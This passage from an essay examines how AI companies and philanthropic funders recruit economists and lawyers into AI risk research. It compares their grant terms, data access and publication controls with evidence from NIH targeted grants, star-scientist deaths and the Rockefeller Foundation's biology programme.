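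Philip Trammell, who surveyed growth models with Korinek and now heads economics at Epoch AI, doubted in the same interview that such preferences would keep most spending on human work. He gave the example of a Mongolian long ago, who might have predicted that once automation supplied all the yurts and yogurt anyone wanted, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

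Imas's first large project at DeepMind is about the timing of economic change. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes how well an AI agent does a particular task, such as writing code (competence), from how well agents work together (coordination). A firm that gives 100 programmers a better coding tool gains competence, but its managers still have to coordinate the programmers' work.

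The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when the next piece of work is cheaper to buy from others than to organise inside the firm. Imas argues that AI agents who coordinate well enough could break this limit and produce an economy very different from today's. He expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. He also notes that most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination, so people who rely on them may miss the most important change.

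If this argument led DeepMind to test its models for coordination, the newcomer would have changed the company's agenda. There has been little time for that, since the essay came out only on 29 October 2026. It would also be hard to say whose idea it was, because DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is one of the essay's three authors.

The group had already published on policy. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven ways for governments to manage the disruption, considering people's welfare and agency, feasibility, and whether each policy would work in different scenarios. A related DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method to assess 24 policies. It favours a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with incomes below a certain level. Jacobs and Imas's essay appeared two months after the announcement of Imas's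 appointment, so some of this work may have begun before he arrived.

Joseph Levine (2026) also wrote, after three weeks at DeepMind, that he had a lot of flexibility to study his interest, the effects of transformative AI on poorer countries. The company is stricter about who can apply for some posts. Google DeepMind's job listing *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) accepts doctorates in subjects from law to sociology but requires two years of experience in AI or machine learning research.

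Google, DeepMind's parent company, also pays economists who stay at their universities. Its *AI and economy researchers* lists eight scholars who each receive $100,000 in unrestricted funding, computing resources and early access to new models. Their subjects include small businesses, innovation and how workers delegate tasks to AI. David Autor of MIT, a well-known economist of work and technology, has a three-year visiting fellowship, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*.

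### Anthropic's grants become much larger

Anthropic publishes a series called the Economic Index, with data on how people use its AI, Claude. In 2025 it added the Economic Futures programme, which offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research, along with advice on the Index data and $5,000 of credit for using Claude. Recipients had to present their findings within six months. The company wanted academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students with strong quantitative skills.

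Its questions included how quickly new jobs were appearing compared with how quickly AI was displacing old ones, why productivity figures might not rise as AI improved, and how governments should tax an economy that depended less on labour. Applicants could propose other questions. Anthropic also invited short policy proposals for meetings in Washington and London, asking for ideas that governments or organisations could adopt within 18 months.

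In June 2026 Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework, its own set of proposals for several possible economic futures. A month later it committed $200 million to testing such proposals. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) has five priorities:

- how firms introduce AI, for instance whether workers do better when they help design the system;
- retraining and job placement, including a "fire drill" that would rapidly expand selected programmes for job seekers in one state;
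- income support for people whose jobs do not come back, such as unemployment insurance that lasts longer when an industry is in trouble;
- ways to give workers a share of AI's profits before disruption arrives, such as capital accounts or dividends;
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs in schools, parks and community health.

The fund will mainly support projects of $5 million to $30 million and will not directly support any below $1 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for between seven and 40 projects. The $1 million minimum for direct grants is 20 times the largest grant of 2025.

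Universities, research institutes and non-profits with a record of large field experiments can apply. Individuals can lead projects only through an institution. A doctoral student who could have spent $30,000 analysing the Economic Index in 2025 would now have to join a team running something like a guaranteed-income pilot. The rules also exclude most theorists, who need time more than money, and anyone who wants to check cheaply whether Claude's users are typical workers. The minimum therefore rules out much of the research most likely to cast doubt on the company's data, although there is no sign that Anthropic intended this.

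Smaller projects may still get funding indirectly, because the company is interested in partners who could run a programme of small pilots. It also welcomes ambitious proposals outside the five priorities, though it is less likely to fund them.

Anthropic said it moved to larger grants because it expected them to have more impact and had found many small ones hard to manage. It did not cite any grantee's findings as a reason for the new priorities. Several of the questions were not new, since the 2025 list already covered retraining, income support and taxation. The framework may include a proposal from the Washington or London meeting, which would mean that outside economists helped to write the fund's questions, but Anthropic credited none of them when it announced the fund.

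The Anthropic Institute's agenda of May 2026, which also contains the questions for lawyers described earlier, is broader. In the economic section, Anthropic asks what will happen to industries if three people can do work that once took 300, and how people will become experts if AI does the junior jobs they used to learn from. It also asks whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. This last question concerns Anthropic's own conduct, and taking it seriously might require the company to sell less.

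Anthropic expects the institute's research to shape company decisions, such as what data to release. Anthropic has also promised to revise the list, and readers can then compare the versions. They could attribute a change to an economist only if the company explained it.

Korinek, who in 2021 had questioned Open Philanthropy's focus on growth figures, now has a post at the institute. He kept some distance from it in a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), stating in the slides that the views were his own and that he did the research at the University of Virginia.

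### A departure from OpenAI

OpenAI's economists used to work in AGI Readiness, a policy research group that prepared for much more powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that the group's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up the group. The economists went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, whom OpenAI had hired that year as its first chief economist.

The team's best-known work is a study of who uses ChatGPT and for what, written with the Harvard labour economist David Deming. Harvard Gazette's *ChatGPT usage appears 'more wholesome and practical' than researchers expected* (2025) quotes Deming as saying that the results were not a very good story for people predicting huge productivity gains. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish at least one study that did not support the biggest claims about its product.

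In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left OpenAI that September, frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's summary of WIRED's account, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member had left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable results, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

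Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

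Cunningham complained about which results OpenAI published, but Friedlander's reply addresses whether the company was doing too little research. A company can publish more papers every year and still hold back unfavorable results. If five sound studies found that AI increased hiring, five others found an equal decrease, and the company published only the five that found an increase, readers would conclude that AI increases hiring, although every published figure was correct.

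The evidence that OpenAI did this is limited. It comes mostly from anonymous sources and internal messages, and eWeek's summary does not identify a paper that the company blocked. Brundage gave a similar reason when he left, saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him, but his work covered much more than economics. Two people who knew the company well had complained about publication within a year, which makes the charge plausible but does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding.

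### The Economic Research Exchange

Six months after WIRED's report, OpenAI began to pay outside economists. OpenAI (2026) announced the Economic Research Exchange on 8 June 2026 and said it wanted credible, independent evidence. It was looking for empirical researchers in fields such as labour economics, education, public finance and development.

The call for proposals, also by OpenAI (2026), covers ten areas: labour markets, employers' behaviour, household welfare, education, unequal access, small businesses, the public sector, innovation, market structure and how to measure AI's value. Research in some of these areas could embarrass the company. Under market structure, for example, OpenAI asks whether firms are becoming dependent on AI platforms, and it runs one of the largest.

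Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant. A six-month project would receive $70,000 and a year-long one $115,000, far too little to qualify for Anthropic's fund. After signing a confidentiality agreement, researchers also get approved data on how people use OpenAI's products, but never the conversations themselves. They or their assistants must do the analysis, because OpenAI's economists will not extract data for individual projects.

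Applicants have to explain how usage data would help answer their question, which favours questions about people who already use AI. One of the ten areas covers who is not benefiting and why, but usage records don't include people who have never opened ChatGPT, so researchers would also need a survey or another source.

OpenAI gives priority to researchers who have already published in the area they propose to study. This is a sensible way to get good research quickly, but it means the Exchange tends to select people who were already interested in the question before funding was available. OpenAI says on the application form that it may interview applicants whose proposals match its current priorities and test the technical skills of whoever would do the analysis.

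OpenAI says the Exchange received nearly 500 applications. Its collaborators page lists 14 individuals or teams, comprising 19 researchers, so about 3% of applications succeeded. Most of the researchers are at American universities, including Chicago, Harvard and Berkeley, but a few work in Brussels, Paris or Japan. Three other economists work part-time at OpenAI, where they lead their own work, and three doctoral students are visiting researchers.

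Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University, one of the chosen researchers, studies AI and economic development, a subject that fits the list only loosely. None of the ten areas is specifically about poor countries, although unequal access comes close and the announcement included development among the desired fields. Björkegren was already updating a paper on the subject when he discussed his work at an OpenAI event, so he probably did not need OpenAI to suggest the topic. Google also funds him, for research on AI in science and in low-income countries.

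Researchers keep their independence in designing and analysing a study, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through a company review. OpenAI says the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly specific, but a reviewer could use the fourth either to request a useful note about an unrepresentative sample or to press for a more flattering introduction.

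In its call, OpenAI set no time limit for the review and didn't say who would settle a disagreement. The contracts may cover both, but until they are public, outsiders can't tell whether a researcher could publish over OpenAI's objection. LawAI's terms are much clearer, since its academic fellows can publish without approval. OpenAI's projects also don't have to end in a published paper, because a memo counts as the required written output.

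### Who controls the questions, the data and publication

A researcher can be free in one of these respects and dependent in another.

| Programme | Questions | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's economics group | The company chose the broad subject, and Imas is developing the research programme | Staff can work with Google's usage data | Much of the work appears through the company's own institute |
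| Google's outside grants | Scholars lead their own inquiries | Computing and early access to models, with no promise of usage data | Google describes the money as unrestricted |
| Anthropic's $200 million fund | Five priorities, with room for other proposals | Mostly from experiments that grantees run | Anthropic wants grantees to share results publicly at key milestones |
| The Anthropic Institute | A company list, open to feedback | Information from inside the company | The company publishes its staff's findings |
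| OpenAI's Exchange | Ten areas, with room for others that fit the programme | Approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI reviews work before release |

Anthropic's fund influences which questions economists study more than Google's grants do, because few economists could run a $5 million experiment without a sponsor. But a university that runs such an experiment will normally collect its own data, and the funder would find it hard to hide an unfavorable result. The Exchange offers economists a wider choice of questions and access to records they could not get elsewhere. In return, they accept a review by the company that owns the records.

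DeepMind's staff have more access to the company but are less independent of it. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the DeepMind Institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Legg, who co-wrote an essay with Imas for the institute's publication, is also its editor-in-chief, according to the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026). The founders say that contributors will not always agree, and an essay is not a peer-reviewed article, but an outside editor would have been freer to reject this one.

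### Do economists need the companies' data?

The best argument for economists to work with an AI company is that it can see what people do with AI. Its usage records show what workers asked an AI to do, whereas surveys rely on what workers remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic has long held that safety researchers need close contact with the most advanced systems, and it applies the same reasoning to economics.

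*Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) describes an analysis of 15 million interactions with Google's products from more than 150 countries, with personal details removed. No university could have assembled these records without Google. People used AI for work in 68% of occupations, which together account for 90% of American employment. In a typical job, however, they used it for only about 21% of tasks, and fewer than 10% of work interactions fully automated a task.

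The finding is reassuring for people worried about jobs, and it comes from a company with a reason to reassure them. Iscenko and Strand list the products it leaves out, including Google's business platforms and AI agents that write software, where automation may be more common. Anthropic has reported more automation among its own users, according to Axios (2026). An economist with access to only one company's records could not tell whether the difference comes from the customers, the products or the way each company sorts conversations.

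Google employees wrote the report, and Iscenko and Strand thank Autor and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle for their contributions. Both are distinguished outsiders, but Autor is Google's visiting fellow and Coyle is one of its academic advisers. Their involvement probably improved the report, but it is a weaker check than a separate team with its own access to the data would be.

Usage records are also less useful for some of the most important questions. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases, and fees fall. The number of lawyers rises by half if clients then want three times as much legal work, but falls by a quarter if they want only one and a half times as much. Usage records would show lawyers using AI heavily either way. To distinguish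 the two outcomes, an economist needs data on prices, sales and payrolls, which AI companies mostly do not have.

Commercial interests can push results in different directions. OpenAI's critics suspect it of playing down job losses, while David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". Neither accusation proves that any study is wrong, but readers who want to correct for a company's interest first have to work out what that interest is.

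Britain is trying to depend less on any one company's data. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced a public research body on 8 June, the same day OpenAI launched its Exchange. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, chairs it. The government accepts that AI companies observe usage at scale but says that each "sees only a partial picture". More than 20 large employers have agreed to share data on how they use AI, and officials are exploring what tax records and national statistics they could add.

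Such a body could link AI use to wages and employment, which a company can't easily do alone, but it will still need the companies' help. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate and share insights, building on data they already publish, but they have not promised to hand over their full records. The Anthropic Institute's own list of questions includes what rules and tools would let people outside the companies study real-world AI use.

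### Economists who had the questions already

Outside economists had reached many of the same questions. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their question is close to OpenAI's about which occupations are losing workers and Anthropic's about junior roles. The paper came out after both companies' lists, so its date does not prove that the economists thought of the question first. But Brynjolfsson was studying technology and jobs before the Future of Life Institute drew on his work in 2015, so his interest in the subject did not depend on an AI company.

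The evidence is similar for DeepMind's question about the distribution of resources after AGI. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) had already examined what role labour might keep in a world with AGI, and listed inequality first among eight policy challenges. But Korinek had some connection to AI risk research, since the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, also hosts the paper. The question may have passed from AI risk researchers to economists and then to DeepMind.

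The companies mostly joined a discussion that economists were already having about jobs and productivity, and ChatGPT had given both groups a reason to pay attention. Universities fund the same topics. The University of Chicago's *AI in the Workplace Fellows* study AI's effects on firms, workers and markets, much as OpenAI's grantees do. The companies have contributed more of their own work on the coordination of AI agents and on whether developers could control how fast AI is adopted.

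Company money may now affect who can independently check the results. Björkegren and Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University both appear on Google's list of funded scholars and among OpenAI's collaborators. A researcher with two sponsors depends less on either one, but still has ties to the industry. Microsoft has its own fellows, whose 2026 theme is how firms at the forefront of AI are changing work, according to its *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*. If most specialists eventually have such ties, journals will find it harder to choose independent reviewers.

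METR's page *Tom Cunningham* lists the economist's earlier jobs at Facebook, Twitter and a Stockholm research institute, none of them obviously connected with AI risk. OpenAI recruited him to study the effects of its product, and he helped to research how people use ChatGPT. He moved to a question central to AI risk research only after leaving OpenAI. He now works for METR on what AI systems can do, including how long a task they can complete and how quickly AI might improve if it helped to build its own successors.

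## What directed funding did in other sciences

Nobody can observe what the economists and lawyers in the AI cases would have studied without the money. Researchers have come closer to answering that question for biology and medicine, where they can compare thousands of grants and decades of published papers.

### The price of a change of subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American academic medical research, runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also issues requests for applications, which name a subject and set money aside for it, much like the calls that AI risk funders publish. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

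According to the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers measured how far a funding call was from a scientist's earlier work using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine built to suggest related articles. Two documents get a high score if both often mention the same rare topics. If one topic is a hundred times rarer than another and both documents mention the two equally often, the rarer topic adds a hundred times as much to the score. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore score much higher than two papers that share only the topic of DNA.

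Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave more than 20 million pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. The estimate then took three steps:

1. Myers measured how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call was closer to their past papers.
2. He measured how much more likely they were to apply when a call offered more money, allowing for the rivals that a large sum attracts.
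3. He compared the two effects to find how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity.

In one version of the model, a one-standard-deviation rise (a typical amount of variation) in similarity to a call increased the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with about 4 in 10,000 for the same rise in the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

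Myers concluded that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes about four times as much funding. In an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". The paper's appendix gives examples. A virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would test a vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV, still in rhesus monkeys. For an economist who studies how size helps drug companies do research, a similar step would be to study the companies' alliances.

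Awards under the NIH's calls were about 8% larger in the first year than awards in the open competitions, or about 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. These awards were nowhere near four times as large, so most winners had probably not moved far from their earlier research.

The fourfold figure could be too high, because the NIH often issues calls on subjects that scientists have neglected. If scientists avoid a subject because it is dull or risky, some of the extra money compensates them for that rather than for changing direction. But the NIH also issues calls in response to requests from Congress, which may favour subjects that scientists already find promising, and that would make the figure too low.

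Targeted research may still be worth its price. Myers found that more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, and that this might more than offset the extra cost. But the appendix offers little evidence that targeted grants improved a scientist's work more than open ones did. In the version with the most controls, winning either kind of grant raised applicants' scores by about 7% on a measure based on the journals in which they later published. In other versions the benefit of a targeted grant ranged from 2% to 18%, but it never differed clearly from that of an open grant.

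### Would AI risk funders face the same price?

If similarity matters this much, a funding call will mostly attract people already close to its subject. A lawyer who starts publishing on AI liability a year after a call may have needed only a small incentive. The agenda-first account is therefore a weaker explanation of why researchers from distant fields arrive, especially where grants were small, as in 2015.

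Other parts of the estimate apply poorly to AI risk research. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes subject may need new machines, whereas an economist or a philosopher mainly needs time. Myers also studied mostly established scientists, with only about 20% of the applications to NIH calls in his productivity analysis coming from new investigators. Many recruits to AI risk research are students or recent graduates, who have less specialised knowledge to give up and should need less money to switch.

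An NIH grant also differs from a company salary because it mostly pays for research at a university where the scientist already works, so quadrupling the grant doesn't quadruple anyone's pay. An AI company can raise a researcher's own income and provide data that no university has. Myers's figure doesn't measure how many economists would change subject for such an offer.

Scientists who ignored an NIH call could enter the open competitions instead, which drew about six times as many applications as the calls did in the data Myers analysed. People already working on AI risk have fewer alternatives to Coefficient Giving, so it could probably redirect them cheaply. Attracting a professor with secure funding elsewhere could still be expensive.

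*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) supports the idea that alternatives matter. It found that political tension between the United States and China made it harder for American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to win funding, and that many changed topics. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without Chinese collaborators, while those who switched did not differ significantly from that comparison group. Losing funding for an old topic may therefore lead scientists to switch even if they would have turned down a modest offer to do so, although those who switched may have been the ones who found it easiest.

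Physicists also tend to make the easiest move available. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models how high-energy physicists shifted their attention as research priorities changed. The overall pattern was close to the one that would require the least new learning. The model treats everyone in a research area as equally able to move, so it probably understates how hard it would be to move a large share of them.

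Funders can also overestimate their success if they judge it by proposals instead of results. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares large European and American health programmes, using both project descriptions and the resulting papers. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects, but its effect on the papers was more moderate. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about relabelled proposals in the 2015 competition.

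### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61.

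The study used the same similarity algorithm as Myers's to find articles closely related to each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life. Each set of related articles made up a small field. One star was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. A paper from his laboratory on how yeast forms spores had 72 related articles, some by people he may never have met.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for similar papers by stars who were still alive. A matching paper had to appear in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its leading author had to be within five years of the dead star's age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. The two groups had developed similarly before the deaths, so a later difference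 was probably due to the deaths.

| Activity in the dead star's fields | Change relative to matched fields |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5%, not statistically clear |
| Papers by the star's past collaborators | −21% |
| Papers by everyone else | +9% |
| NIH grants behind papers by everyone else | +12% |
| Papers by everyone else that became part of the most-cited 1% | +38% |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a small percentage rise among everyone else could make up for their decline. In a field that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, collaborators would write about 9 instead of 11, and others about 97 instead of 89.

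The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the field, not from the star's competitors. Few of these newcomers were beginners. Their papers were on the field's central topics, but the growth was in papers that cited only work from outside the field. The newcomers also tended to draw on more recent research.

This is good evidence for part of the newcomer-first account. Established researchers entered a field and brought new ideas, and the study contains no sign that a funder had asked them to. Grants rose along with papers, but the grant system let scientists propose their own projects. However, the death had removed a reason to stay away, so the newcomers did not act entirely on their own initiative. They also mostly brought new ideas to questions the field already had, so they did not clearly change its agenda.

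### Barriers to outsiders in a small field

Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the stars had deliberately kept people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH review panels and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of stars with above-average citations, compared with about 4% after the deaths of other stars.

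The star's collaborators may still have influenced whether outsiders entered the field. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but there was no clear rise where more had. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter fields in which researchers cited one another heavily or often worked together. These comparisons are tentative, because fields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

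AI risk research is small and close-knit, which might discourage entry in the same way. If outsiders need a sign that they are welcome, a funder's call could provide one. New people would then arrive after the call, as the agenda-first account predicts, even if they had been interested for years. In that case the call would have worked mainly as an invitation, and the money might have mattered less.

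Azoulay and colleagues suggest that restricting entry may help a field at its inception, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. They also found that the newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote more in the fields of the star scientists who had died but less elsewhere. An economist who takes up AI risk may similarly give up other useful research, and funders' reports on the growth of the field leave out that loss.

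The findings come from American life scientists, most of whom relied on one large public agency for funding, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that other fields work the same way. In AI risk research, an outsider may have to ask for money from the organisation whose assumptions they want to challenge. Another difference is that an economist who needs AI companies' records can't enter the subject simply by writing a paper.

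### Warren Weaver's plan for biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's programme in biology is a much closer parallel. Before the Second World War, large private foundations were the main patrons of American academic science. In *The Management of Science*, Kohler describes how the Rockefeller Foundation went from avoiding choices about research to making them systematically.

In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies mostly paid for buildings and endowments at leading universities. Between 1923 and 1929, one of their boards gave $16 million to the natural sciences, only 1.6% of it directly for research. The trustees feared that supporting particular scientists under a general plan would look like "dictating the course of scientific research". But universities grew too large for the Rockefeller Foundation to keep influencing all of academic science by giving capital. In 1928 it reorganised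 and began to concentrate on the advancement of knowledge.

The new division for natural sciences had no settled subject at first. One director, a plant physiologist, wanted to study photosynthesis, enzymes and vitamins, but resigned in 1931. The foundation's president, a mathematical physicist, then chose a former colleague, Warren Weaver, who took over in 1932. Weaver, also a physicist, thought quantum mechanics was a passing fashion and believed the future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Kohler remarks that this was what the president and trustees wanted to hear.

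Weaver planned specific research schemes and looked for scientists to carry them out. He funded biological research using tools such as isotopes, ultracentrifuges (which separate molecules by spinning them very fast) and X-ray crystallography. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes how he paid physicists, chemists and mathematicians willing to take up biological questions. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes him as asking why people seemed to know "so much more about atoms than we do about men". In 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology".

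For the scientists Weaver paid, this looks like commissioned recruitment, because the foundation chose the general problem and he went out to find people from other disciplines. But Weaver was new to biology too, and wasn't sure that a physicist could run such a programme. The foundation finalized its agenda only after it hired him, so he and the foundation influenced each other.

### Did the foundation create molecular biology?

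Historians long credited Weaver's programme with a central part in the rise of molecular biology. In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am disputed this. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) reviews her argument and the replies from Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst.

Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but denied that it had built the discipline of molecular biology, which she dated to the 1960s. Although the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, this does not show that it created the field. She described the programme as a transfer of techniques, in which physics "colonised" biology and the foundation paid well-chosen scientists to apply physical tools to living things. Governments also put large sums into science during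 and after the Second World War, which makes it harder to credit the foundation's 1930s plan with creating the discipline.

Yoxen thought that, besides supplying tools, the foundation had picked out measurable phenomena common to all organisms and tried to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Fuerst likewise held that physics had helped to define the new discipline's problems. Abir-Am replied that both had mistaken the foundation's philosophical outlook for a policy it had put into practice.

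The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. A foundation's plans and memos can show that its officers wanted biologists to think like physicists. To show that the plan worked, a historian would also have to find the foundation's questions in the research that founded the discipline, and rule out that scientists had come to those questions in some other way.

Kohler's account of Weaver as an active manager is compatible with much of what Abir-Am says, because a manager can choose projects energetically without founding a discipline. García Deister quotes a later work in which Kohler wrote that Weaver's main concern was to help people who worked across disciplines, not to solve particular problems. If so, the foundation's influence came more from whom it supported than from the questions it set.

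García Deister also warns about hindsight, using the example of a 1961 discovery by François Jacob and Jacques Monod. They showed how bacteria control the genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, so that these genes are largely inactive when lactose is absent. Historians often present the discovery as the solution to a fundamental problem of biology, and gene control is one of the problems the foundation is said to have funded. But scientists reformulate problems as they work. Someone who looks back from the discovery for a matching item in a funder's plan will probably find one, particularly if the plan is broad.

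The same mistake is easy to make with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 list of AI risk questions. The list is so broad that almost any later paper on AI and the law resembles something on it, and the resemblance alone is little reason to credit the institute for the paper.

Funding for AI risk research resembles Weaver's methods more than the NIH's. Kohler notes that individual managers at the later government agencies had less discretion because of the agencies' scale and their use of outside reviewers. Coefficient Giving plans to have its staff look for gaps and fill them, which would give the staff a role much like Weaver's. The gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose at RAND resemble Weaver's support for people.

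The programme also suggests how a funder might avoid some of the costs Myers measured. Weaver often asked physicists and chemists to apply techniques they already knew to a new subject. AI risk funders do something similar when they ask an economist to put AI into a growth model or a tort lawyer to write about damages. These recruits have to learn about AI, but they can still use most of their training.

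In Weaver's day, according to Kohler, companies designed and carried out the research they paid for, and affected academic science only indirectly, by employing people whom universities had trained. Today AI companies employ economists and also pay professors who stay at their universities, so they compete with foundations for the same people and help decide what academics study. There has also been much less time to judge the results. The discipline that historians argue over took about thirty years to emerge after Weaver's appointment, while the first open call in AI risk research was less than twelve years ago.

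## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve of the cases. "Unknown" means that the public record is inconclusive. A change of agenda counts only if it can be traced to what the recruits produced.

| Case | Question in writing | Money or hire | First output | Traceable change of agenda | Share of outsiders | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
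| Future of Life Institute competition | January 2015 | September 2015 | By April 2017 | Unknown; the 2018 round turned to technical research | Unknown; at most 29 of 37 grants | Unknown |
| Report on explosive growth | Unknown; before June 2021 | Unknown | June 2021 | Unknown | Unknown; the author was on the funder's staff | Open Philanthropy, which also published reviews |
| CSET | 2016, in general terms | January 2019 | 2020 or earlier | Unknown for the funder | 5 of 7 founding staff, excluding operations | CSET |
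| Information-security appeal | June 2019 | February 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Aimed at insiders | Does not apply |
| RAND report on model weights | Unknown | Gifts from April 2023; link unknown | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | RAND |
| OpenAI's call for social scientists | February 2019 | Second half of 2019 | By April 2021 | Yes, for the research team | None of the 4 main researchers | Unknown |
| LawAI | January 2021 | By August 2020 | Unknown | Yes, within LawAI | No founders; 14 of 35 at the 2022 summer institute | Academic fellows control their own work |
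| Gabriel Weil on liability | January 2015, by a different funder | Unknown | Early 2024 | Unknown | Probably 1 of 1 | Unknown |
| Philosophy fellowship | August 2022 | January 2023 | February 2023 | Unknown; the Center studied AI wellbeing in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's economists | By November 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Partly the company |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures | 2025 | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for the 2025 grants |
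| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | June 2026 | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI reviews work before release |

In six cases the funder or company clearly wrote the question before it paid or hired anyone to answer it: the 2015 competition, CSET, OpenAI's 2019 call, the philosophy fellowship, and the economics programmes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The agenda-first account predicts this order, but any published call would produce it too, because the funder has to write the question before it can pay a winner, whether or not the winner was already interested.

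The table also leaves out anyone who took up AI risk without being paid by a funder or company. If a hundred economists began studying the subject and ten of them did so by answering calls, only those ten could appear in the table. The cases can therefore show how recruitment worked, but not what share of newcomers came through it.

Even in 2015, the funder took up a question that AI researchers had already raised. A week before the call, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, announced that most of Musk's money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that Musk made the pledge after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter on the subject. Researchers therefore persuaded the donor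 before his money was used to recruit other researchers. But the people Musk credited worked on AI, so the account in which the agenda came first still holds for most of the economists and lawyers.

### Money and papers across the field

A dataset published in July 2026 gives a wider view than the individual cases. It records 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. To track funding, its compiler collected 79 grants with a stated amount and year, worth about $764 million, and kept them separate from funders' annual totals to avoid counting the same money twice. To track research, the compiler searched titles and abstracts on a preprint server, where scientists post papers that journals may not yet have accepted. The compiler used phrases associated with 23 topics and counted the matches for each year from 2015.

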